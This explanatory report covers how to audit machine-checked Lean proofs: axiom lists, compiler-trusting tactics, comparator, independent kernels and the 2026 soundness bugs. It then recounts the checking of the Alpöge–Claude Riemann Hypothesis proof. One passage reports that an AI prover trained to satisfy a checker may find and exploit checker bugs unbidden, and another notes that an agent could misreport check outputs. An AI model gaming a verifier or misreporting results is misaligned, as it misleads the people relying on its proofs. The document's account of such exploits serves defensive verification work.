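The first theorem uses only the three standard axioms. The axiom list for `disguised_sum` includes a false axiom that a search for `sorry` would miss. Rute would in principle accept an axiom that stands for an earlier result, but he thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

The list leaves out hypotheses, such as the one in PrimeGapsLib, and it is only as reliable as the Lean session that prints it. In 2023, Jannis Limperg used Lean's programming features to produce a proof of a false statement, and the command did not flag the proof.

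#### 4. Look for steps that trust the compiler

Lean can prove some claims by calculation. The tactic `decide` runs the calculation in the kernel, while `native_decide` compiles it to machine code, runs it and records the answer as an axiom. `native_decide` is much faster, but the proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on every compiled function the calculation uses.

Trail of Bits, a security company, used a fault in one such function to write a few lines that Lean accepted as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows that this proof depends on a fourth axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, besides the three standard ones, which means that it relies on the compiler being correct. Older versions of Lean use other names for such an axiom, such as `Lean.ofReduceBool`. Honest authors use the `native_decide` tactic too, and Boris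 Alexeev admitted that he had unknowingly posted proofs with it. Harmonic's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad also used it, so Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that they were fine. If no such axiom appears, a compiler fault of this kind can't have helped to prove the theorem, though the kernel could still be at fault.

#### 5. Run comparator against a trusted statement

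None of the steps so far confirms that `main_theorem` is the right theorem. For that, the auditor needs a challenge file, which for the Riemann Hypothesis is very short:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem main_theorem : RiemannHypothesis := by
  sorry
```

The claimant's version, with a real proof, goes in `Solution.lean`. A configuration file tells the tool what to compare:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
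  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["main_theorem"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

According to Lean FRO's *Comparator*, the tool then does the following:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can change on the machine.
2. It exports the compiled results as plain data.
3. It checks that every definition behind the theorem's statement is the same in both files.
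4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It sends the whole solution through the kernel again and, with the last setting above, through nanoda, an independent checker.

A solution that redefines "prime" as "odd" fails at step 3, and `disguised_sum` fails at step 4. The guarantee holds only if the challenge file is trustworthy, the sandbox works and the kernel has no relevant bug. The guarantee also fails if the auditor has already compiled the solution on the same machine, since the solution's code might have altered the challenge file, so the earlier steps belong in a virtual machine.

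Comparator offers less protection when a challenge asks for an answer as well as a proof. For example, a challenge might ask the solver to define a proposition `Answer` and prove it equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The intended answer is `True` or `False`, but a solver could define `Answer` as the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which would make the equivalence trivial. Lean FRO therefore insists on a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the solver supplies a definition.

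#### 6. Replay the proof

Comparator's final step already replays the proof. For a project without a challenge file, the auditor can use lean4checker, which Reservoir describes as rechecking compiled Lean files with the kernel. Replaying catches theorems that Lean recorded without checking. A debugging option in Lean skips the kernel, which can let a false theorem through with no suspicious axioms.

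A replay can't detect a bug in the kernel, because it uses the same kernel. Someone could also design a compiled file to attack the program that loads it, so comparator generally avoids loading compiled files.

#### 7. Export the proof to independent checkers

The program `lean4export` writes out the definitions, statements and proof terms as data that other programs can check without running Lean. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which anyone can verify regardless of who produced it.

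The export contains no tactics or other programs for the checker to run. Hostile source code might change how Lean displays a theorem or interfere with other files on the machine, but none of that code runs when a separate checker reads the export. Even if the source tampered with the export as it was being written, the tampering would do no harm as long as the result contained a valid proof of the trusted statement. The auditor is in effect auditing the export, not the source, and so must compare the export's statement and axioms with the trusted ones.

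The proof data can still trigger a bug in the checker that reads it. Running several different checkers is meant to reduce that risk.

### Independent and verified checkers

Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of programs that check Lean proofs, listed 36 entries in late November 2026, though some are versions of the same program. Volunteers have written checkers in Haskell, COBOL and even TeX, the typesetting language. These are the results for the official kernel and four of the others:

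| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected, of 97 | Valid proofs accepted, of 150 | Time to check Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, Lean 4.35.0 | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 40.3 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 | 144 | 17.0 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 | 144 | 9.6 minutes |

The times are estimated from the number of instructions each program executed. None of the five accepted an invalid proof. Nanoda, con-leche and con-ron declined the tests missing from their totals, which the rules allow when a test uses features a program doesn't support. Lean4lean wrongly rejected seven valid proofs, which is inconvenient but can't lead anyone to believe a false theorem. A perfect score is only partly reassuring, because the tests cover just the faults that somebody has thought of.

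Chris Bailey wrote nanoda as a separate implementation of Lean's rules. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean so that he could prove theorems about it, and he has proved some about parts of the program. While developing lean4lean in 2025, he found a soundness bug in the official kernel.

The checkers con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to a statement by Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative reported in Mint (2026). Such a proof starts from a formal description of Lean's rules and shows that the checker accepts only proofs that are valid under that description. It covers every possible input, including those designed by an attacker, whereas tests cover only the inputs people try. It should therefore rule out faults such as a missing check.

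A correctness proof has limits:

- **The description may be wrong.** If it allows something that Lean's logic shouldn't, the checker will faithfully allow it too.
- **Other software may fail.** The proof doesn't necessarily cover the compiler that turned the checker into machine code, the operating system or the hardware.
- **The proof itself needs a checker.** One of the arena's test files is named con-leche and is 669 MB, so it is presumably the program together with its correctness proof. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accept it, which makes the argument less circular than if con-leche had only checked itself.
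- **Some assumption must remain.** By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency. A proof that the whole system never yields a falsehood must therefore assume something stronger than the system.

### Soundness bugs disclosed in 2026

A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false. Lean isn't unusual in having had them. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In the summer of 2026, though, people found them in Lean unusually fast:

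| Disclosed | Fault | Found by | First fixed in | Which other checks worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel did not fully check one kind of definition | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.32.1 | Comparator was unaffected |
| 25 July | The kernel skipped a type check in some nested data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI | 4.32.2 | Current nanoda caught it; comparator alone and a week-old nanoda did not |
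| 10 August | The kernel failed to recognize some propositions | Not stated | 4.33.0 | Comparator needed nanoda as well |
| 21 August | The kernel misclassified some badly formed terms | Not stated; OpenAI's models wrote one exploit | 4.33.1 | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean is probably unaffected |
| 21 August | Earlier comparisons could change the result of a later one | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with its internal models | 4.33.1 | Nanoda caught it |
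| September | A compiled string function disagreed with its logical definition | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | 4.34.0-rc1 | The axiom list shows it |

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that exploiting the 22 July bug requires running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and that such a program already has simpler ways to cheat. The bug therefore mattered less than it might seem. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists two more soundness bugs that can't affect users of comparator.

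The bug disclosed on 25 July received the most attention. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' account. Kumar published a repository with a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The "disproof" contained no placeholders, and both the official kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the corrected version the same day.

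The false proof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in the official kernel and one in nanoda. Nanoda's maintainers had fixed their bug a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. He had a commercial reason to publicize the problem, since his company uses a rival verified checker that he helped to write.

The bug Trail of Bits reported affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, but it was not in the kernel. A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory-safety part within about 90 minutes of the report and merged it within about three hours. Another contributor corrected the remaining disagreement within five days.

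Two further problems show why it helps to write a checker in another language. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a memory error that could have led the official kernel to accept a falsehood on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. Official Linux releases also used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, that had bugs that could produce wrong results. Kernels that use neither Lean's runtime nor GMP avoid both problems.

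Honest proofs are unlikely to have triggered the Collatz bug, because Lean normally catches the same error before it reaches the kernel. AI systems are a greater concern, because one that learns to produce whatever the checker accepts may find a bug without being asked to, as DeepSeek's prover did. AI also helped find at least four of the six bugs in the table. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that the bugs were found close together because models had become strong enough to find them.

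### Do several checkers make error negligible?

The usual argument for running several checkers is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as the Hindustan Times puts it. The argument works if the checkers fail independently. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a particular false proof. Three independent checkers would all accept it with probability

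0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three have the same fault. The total becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001,

which is about a thousand times higher. Adding seven more checkers with the same shared fault would leave it almost unchanged.

Checkers can share a fault in several ways. Carneiro ported lean4lean's handling of data types from the official kernel, so lean4lean inherited the Collatz bug. Con-leche and con-ron declined the same nine tests in the arena, which suggests that they share a design despite being written in different languages. Even checkers with nothing else in common may rely on the same export program. If that program dropped a condition from a statement, they would all read the wrong statement, and comparator might not detect the error because it exports the trusted file in the same way.

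The formal statement is also shared. In the audit of Formal Conjectures, 3 of 100 statements were weaker than intended. Using that figure for the chance of a weak statement gives

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.001 ≈ 0.031,

or about 1 in 32. Extra checkers do nothing to reduce this. For a heavily examined statement such as the Riemann Hypothesis, the chance should be much smaller, but the reason is that people have read and tested the statement.

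The 2026 record doesn't support independence either. Four of the kernel bugs in the table could apparently survive export. Nanoda caught two of them, an outdated version missed a third because of its own bug, and the current version missed the fourth. The sample is small and people were looking for bugs, so it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary proofs. It does show that an opponent who knows which checkers an auditor will run can look for a fault in each and combine them, as happened with the Collatz proof. An auditor can't estimate the risk from such an opponent by multiplying each checker's chance of accepting a random false proof.

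These figures are also chances that a wrong proof passes, which is different from the chance that a proof that passed is wrong. Suppose only 1,000 of 100,000 claimed solutions to famous problems are correct, and each wrong one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. About 99 wrong proofs would pass alongside the 1,000 correct ones, so about 9% of accepted proofs would be wrong. This estimate is pessimistic, since most wrong claims come from people who aren't exploiting bugs and whose code often doesn't compile. But the example shows why an unexpected proof from an unknown source deserves more checks than a formalization of a theorem that experts already accept.

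An auditor gains more from one up-to-date checker with a separate design than from several checkers with similar designs. A verified checker also helps because its correctness has been proved. Reading the source can help too. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, which records a bet about Lean, notes that everyone who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. One party to the bet predicts that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. Tricks are much harder to spot by reading when a proof runs to millions of lines.

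## Verifying a proof nobody has read: the Riemann Hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude released on 20 November 2026 has 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge published no paper to go with it. Nobody could tell by reading it whether it was a cheat, as readers of the fake proof about the Collatz conjecture could. In the first few days, confidence in it depended entirely on the formal statement and on the programs that checked the proof.

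Under the hypothesis, every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2, and so lies on a vertical line called the critical line. The zeros determine how precisely a formula can count the primes. If the hypothesis is true, the error ψ(x) − x is at most a constant times √x · (log x)². With that constant set to 1, the error at x = e¹⁰⁰ is at most about two parts in 10¹⁸ of x, compared with about 0.005% under the strong prime number theorem. Known prime counts already show this kind of accuracy. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses by 38,262. A proof guarantees similar accuracy for numbers far too large to check. It also removes a condition from the many theorems proved only by assuming that the hypothesis,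 or a generalized version of it, is true.

### The August result, which people could read

Three months earlier, Claude had produced a smaller result about the same zeros. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, or copies of itself with separate tasks. Two developed the main ideas, and 13 gave them suggestions. Another 30 looked for other ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement. The work used 31 million output tokens, about 0.5% of the Fermat run's total.

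Claude raised the share of zeros at great heights that provably lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, though this does not prove the hypothesis. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) gives the history. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, and Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share do. Levinson reached one third in 1974, and by 2020 others had raised this to 5/12, an increase of about 8 percentage points in 46 years.

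The argument is short enough to outline. Let N be the number of zeros in a range of heights, counting repeated zeros repeatedly. Let s be the number of distinct zeros on the line, and p the number of distinct pairs off it. (Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side.) A classical formula of André Weil turns sums over zeros into sums over primes. Claude used it to build a large symmetric matrix G, which one can then analyse from both sides:

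1. **From the primes.** The diagonal entries of G add up to about N, and the squares of all its entries add up to about 4N/3.
2. **From the zeros.** Apart from small errors, G = P + Q. P comes from zeros on the line and has rank at most s. Q comes from the pairs off the line and has at most p positive eigenvalues.
3. **Linear algebra.** For any such matrices, s ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4p − (the sum of the squares of G's entries), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

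The diagonals of P and Q together add up to N, so 2 tr P + 4 tr Q = 4N − 2 tr P. Now tr P is at most the number of zeros on the line, and adding 2p to that number gives at most N. Hence 2 tr P + 4p ≤ 2N, and

s ≥ 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3.

A better choice of test functions raises the figure from two thirds to 67.25%. Hugh Montgomery found the same two constants in the 1970s for a related question, the second with a colleague, but he had to assume the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude's third step made that assumption unnecessary.

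According to the paper, the method can't be extended to a proof because it relies on properties shared by other functions, including some for which the corresponding hypothesis is false. The paper also notes that no argument of this type can show that more than about 68.2% of the zeros are simple, meaning not repeated. As Centrum.cz's *AI se pustila do řešení Riemannovy hypotézy* (2026) points out, it would be misleading to call the result two thirds of a finished proof.

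People could check this result by reading the paper, which has about 35 pages. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, also a mathematician at Anthropic, studied it and wrote a shorter note for experts, and the specialists Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston examined it at short notice. Claude also wrote a Lean proof that passes comparator and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. The two kinds of check supported each other, whereas in November only the Lean check was available.

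### What Alpöge announced

Alpöge's note is four pages long. He wrote that he believed he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, that the method also settled the generalized version, and that he expected an extended version to follow "with more time". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he posted the note on his personal website without announcing it on social media.

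The proof adapts an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar hypothesis about curves over finite fields, which limits how many points such a curve can have. Stepanov constructed a nonzero function that has a zero repeated many times at each point, just as x³ has a zero repeated three times at 0. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero M times at each point, there are at most D/M points. Mathematicians recognize repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the method does not carry over directly.

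Alpöge's substitute is a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns an automorphic form (a generalization of the modular forms in Wiles's and Viazovska's proofs) with one group of symmetries into an automorphic form with another. Each lift imitates some of the missing multiplicity. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reprints the line that Alpöge expected to astonish his colleagues: Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum of Λ(n) of length X. A sum up to a trillion would take a million lifts.

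Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since worked out more of the method from the code. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarizes his central point, which is that the proof constructs highly divisible objects while a separate estimate limits their size. This resembles Stepanov's idea, which relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial with many zeros must have a high degree. Similarly, a nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ must be at least 2¹⁰⁰. Rubinstein's 265-page draft deduces the hypothesis from one inequality about prime powers, but reduces that inequality to 13 statements that he has not yet proved in classical terms.

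By Alpöge's account, he chose the direction. He had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified problem, and he led Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. Claude then supplied a chain of tens of steps, and he found the steps as surprising as the chain's length. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude compiled the note's timeline, which begins on 6 October with the entry "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with "GRH", the generalized Riemann Hypothesis. According to thezvi, the first entry refers to an announcement by OpenAI. If so, the starting point included a rival company's published work.

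This account is weaker evidence than the Lean code. In a footnote, Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that he particularly lacked expertise in higher-rank automorphic forms, which are central to the method. menow.fr notes that the published documents contain no procedure for members of the public to reproduce the discovery with their own Claude subscription.

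#### Why he released only code

Alpöge presented only Lean, writing that it would be inappropriate to post a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". In a footnote he added that he had amused himself by trying, "and hit 250,000+ pages". Many newspapers reported the number as fact. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said on 23 November that it had been a joke and apologized. The joke does not affect the Lean proof, but he also acknowledged that the code contained many unnecessary developments.

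The release consisted of 14 archives containing 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one file had any comments.

### The first day of checking

On the day of the release, Hindustan Times expected that checking the theorem and its assumptions could take weeks. The Lean and Mathlib communities needed about one day:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 20 November, morning in the US | Alpöge posts the note and the code |
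| Soon afterwards | Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiles the code; dozens of others build it too |
| Saturday 21 November, 13:55 | The Lean and Mathlib communities publish a joint statement certifying the proof |
| 21 November | Rubinstein's four checks finish without errors |
| Sunday 22 November, 16:10 UTC | Sutherland updates his public log; two further checks are still running |
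| 25 November | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic post two much shorter versions |
| 26 November | Rubinstein finishes checking the most compact version |

Compiling probably took up most of the first day. ITHome reports that building the whole library took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, so a build started on Friday morning would have finished early on Saturday. Checking the exported proof took minutes once someone had a compiled copy.

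The joint statement covers four points:

1. **The statement is right.** Alpöge's theorem is Mathlib's existing `RiemannHypothesis`, which is older than the proof.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people built the library without errors and obtained the same export file, as TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports. Identical exports make a fault or tampering on one person's machine very unlikely. The library also directly depends only on Mathlib.
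3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent comparison tools confirmed the match.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did con-leche, con-ron and checkers by other developers. They checked the export, not the source files.

Mint quotes the communities' conclusion, in which they certify that Alpöge had stated the hypothesis correctly and proved it.

### What the individual checks added

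Sutherland and Rubinstein each started from Alpöge's files and published a log. Both checked five theorems, namely the hypothesis itself and four related results. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes Sutherland's log in detail:

| Check | Sutherland | Rubinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Passed | Passed |
| Axioms behind the five theorems | The three standard ones | The three standard ones |
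| Replay every file in Lean's kernel | Passed | Passed |
| nanoda, on the export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds | Accepted all 1,484,729 declarations |
| con-leche, on the export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds | Not among his four checks |
| lean4lean | Passed, five files only after a rerun | Not among his four checks |
| Official kernel, on the full export | Still running on 22 November | Not among his four checks |
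| End-to-end check | Still running on 22 November | Not among his four checks |

The five files that needed a rerun had reached a limit on calculation steps. They passed once Sutherland raised it, so lean4lean had not found a fault in them. The two unfinished checks appear in the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана*. They are less important because Sutherland had already replayed every file in the official kernel, and separate programs had accepted the export. Still, the communities announced "full confidence" before all the checks had finished.

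Sutherland also tested the meaning of Alpöge's theorem by confirming that known equivalents of the Riemann Hypothesis can be derived from it.

Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude helped to check a proof that it had helped to write. However, the evidence is the output of the compiler, the kernel and nanoda rather than Claude's opinion, and Rubinstein has published the scripts, so anyone can run them without Claude. An agent could still misreport an output or set up a check badly, so it helps that Sutherland reached the same results.

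A fault shared by every checker remains possible, but findings from rh-trim, a volunteer project that mapped the code, make it unlikely. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the proof, and the rest builds the tools it needs, including theories that Lean lacked. Removing everything the main theorems don't use shrank the library by only about 8%, although the trimmed version never compiled. An exploit would probably look different, because someone who could prove a falsehood directly would not need millions of lines of number theory, and the final theorem would not depend on most of them.

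The shorter versions are the other piece of evidence. According to ITHome, Sernau says he expanded all the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and then repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The compact version builds in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine and passes comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron. A proof that accidentally relied on an obscure fault would be unlikely to still pass after such a rewrite. The two proofs are not independent, though, because Claude wrote all the code of the new one and started from the old one.

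### What has been certified

The generalized hypothesis in the code concerns Dirichlet L-functions. These are sums like the one for zeta, but with a repeating pattern of coefficients. The simplest interesting one is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …,

which controls how evenly the primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. In Lean, a theorem of this kind can look like this:

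```lean
theorem grh_for_dirichlet (N : ℕ) [NeZero N]
    (χ : DirichletCharacter ℂ N) (s : ℂ)
    (h₀ : 0 < s.re) (h₁ : s.re < 1)
    (hs : DirichletCharacter.LFunction χ s = 0) :
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The character `χ` is the pattern of coefficients, which repeats every `N` terms. `NeZero` means that `N` isn't 0. The hypotheses `h₀` and `h₁` restrict the theorem to zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Some of these functions have harmless extra zeros with real part exactly 0, so the theorem would be false without `h₀`.

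The certification of 21 November names only the classical hypothesis. The version for Dirichlet L-functions has the support of Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks, which cover every N and every pattern. Other claims have less support:

| Claim | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classical Riemann Hypothesis | Certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities; confirmed by Sutherland and Rubinstein |
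| The version for all Dirichlet L-functions | Confirmed by Sutherland and Rubinstein |
| The version for zeta functions of certain number fields | Announced by Axiom Math on 29 November; assumes three outside theorems as axioms |
| The extended hypothesis for all number fields | Alpöge expects a proof with more time |
| L-functions of other kinds | Outside the scope of the code |
| The explanation in Alpöge's note | Outside the scope of any Lean check |

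A number field is a number system made by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions, and each has its own zeta function. A separate check on 30 November confirmed that Axiom Math's extension compiles and uses exactly the three axioms the company declared. Root.cz adds that someone still has to compare those axioms with the published theorems they stand for. Axiom Math's result is therefore conditional in the same way as Theo's formalization of the unit-distance theorem.

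### How long would it take to read?

Suppose a person reads Lean full-time, 2,000 hours a year. At 10 seconds a line, the reader takes in each line without checking it. One minute a line is a rough allowance for following the reasoning.

| Version | Lines | At 10 seconds a line | At one minute a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release | 17,374,215 | 24 years | 145 years |
| Sernau's readable version | About 300,000 | 5 months | 2.5 years |
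| Sernau's compact version | About 76,000 | 5 weeks | 8 months |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because compressed code packs more into each line. Even so, a determined person could read the proof in one of its shorter versions, and a team could divide up the readable one. When ITHome reported on them, no mathematician had read either version from start to finish.

### Anthropic's interest

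Anthropic's shares began trading the day before Alpöge published the note. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, an Associated Press report, puts the proceeds of the share sale at $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* puts them at more than $100 billion. On Friday morning the share price was falling towards the $83 offer price.

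Alpöge wrote that the work came together late on Sunday 15 November. He then sent a message to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that began "Hypothetically, if I were to have ...", and eventually asked whether he could announce it. He wrote that "There was a constraint to respect" but did not say what it was. It may have been the securities rules that limit what a company can publicize while it is selling shares. He called the timing "horrible" and said the obvious cynical view of it was false.

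A proof of the most famous problem in mathematics is excellent advertising for Claude, and it appeared just when the share price needed support. But a company trying to raise as much money as possible would have preferred the news before the share sale. The public record doesn't settle whether Anthropic chose the timing for commercial reasons. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Anthropic declined to comment.

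Anthropic's stake in the result has little bearing on whether the proof is valid, because people outside the company ran the checks on programs it does not control. It matters more for the account of how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. An Anthropic employee is the only source for how much of the mathematics came from Claude, and Anthropic benefits if people believe that most of it did.

### The other proof announced that day

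IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions that a separate study claiming to prove the hypothesis appeared on the same day. This is probably a 940-page manuscript by the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, which takes a different approach. According to thezvi, Masullo says the manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems.

A proof in this form is checked the older way, by specialists who have to find time to read it, and an error on any page could invalidate it. Masullo's manuscript is about seven times as long as Wiles's published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even if it is correct, it would now be a second proof of a theorem, though it could still be valuable if it is easier to understand than Alpöge's.

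### The prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and on 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), to win the prize, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

A set of Lean files on a personal website is unlikely to count as a qualifying publication. Alpöge has said he intends to understand the argument and "to write it properly", but he had published no such paper by early December. If one appeared that month, the institute could not consider an award before December 2028.

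Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the release "an announcement of historic significance" and said the journey from there to real understanding would be long and difficult. He later told BBC News that the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, because its rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication and acceptance, and a certificate from a proof checker satisfies neither requirement. By 1 December, according to Root.cz, critics had raised minor objections to terminology and technical details, but nobody had documented a fundamental error.

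## Understanding a proof after it has been verified

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he presented a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He lacks the kind of understanding that a reader can get from the paper on Claude's smaller theorem from August 2026, which puts at least two thirds of the zeros at great heights on the critical line. That paper explains where the two thirds comes from and why the method can't reach 100%.

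Nobody can yet explain the November proof in this way, or say where it would fail for a different function. Lean's kernel has accepted every step, but it does not distinguish a step that contains the main idea from one that rearranges a sum.

### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticized the plan to make software reliable by proving programs correct. They argued that writing down a proof doesn't make people believe it. Trust in a theorem builds up as its inventor explains the proof to colleagues, referees go over it, and other mathematicians use it, simplify it and connect it with what they already know. In their view, nobody does this for proofs about programs because they are long and dull, so people can only believe such proofs blindly or not at all.

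Alpöge's 17 million lines look much more like those program proofs than like a theorem in a journal. But the kernel detects faulty inferences without the reading that colleagues must do to find errors. Belief in an unread proof can also build gradually, as it did in the days after the release, when one check after another succeeded. This was also a social process, but people examined the checks instead of the argument.

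De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also pointed out that what people want from a program is informal while the program is formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. A kernel cannot make that step formal, and it is where the misstated Erdős problems went wrong. Besides looking for errors, colleagues use and simplify a proof, and so learn what else it can prove. AI systems now do some of this work. Claude helped to shorten the proof, and Axiom Math announced an extension to certain number fields nine days after the release, before anyone had published a full explanation of the original.

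### Proofs that nobody can survey

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a different worry in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and used a computer to check them. Tymoczko thought a proof should be convincing, formalizable and surveyable, where "surveyable" means that a mathematician can read and verify the whole proof. He accepted the theorem, but nobody could survey the computer's part. He therefore thought that mathematicians who called it a proof had changed the meaning of the word to include a kind of experiment.

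He illustrated this with a story about Martians whose best mathematician, Simon, is so reliable that "Simon says" becomes an acceptable step in a proof. Like Simon, Claude produces steps that people can't follow, but they don't have to take its word for them, because Lean's kernel checks the proof term regardless of who wrote it. Similarly, Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four colour theorem let mathematicians trust a small general checker instead of programs written for that one theorem.

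Running the checker is still an experiment on a physical machine, but this seems a weaker objection than Tymoczko thought, since mathematicians rely on fallible memory and on each other even without computers. They accepted the classification of the finite simple groups, which fills hundreds of papers, although no one person had checked all of it. Surveyability also depends on the version. Nobody could survey Alpöge's release in a lifetime, but a person might read the 76,000-line version in under a year.

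### Thurston's objection

William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the argument about Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubt. He thought people already believed the theorem and wanted to understand why it was true. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* recalls his later summary of this view: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

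A kernel check does not answer this objection. Thurston's evidence came from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved the main open theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Other mathematicians then left the field instead of building on his results. He concluded that he had given them answers when they wanted understanding. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much of his time explaining his work and its background so that others could take part, and the subject grew.

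Something similar could happen to number theory if companies keep releasing finished proofs that nobody can follow. Number theorists might also have nobody to ask about the thinking behind a proof, whereas the foliation experts could ask Thurston.

### The Leiden Declaration and its critics

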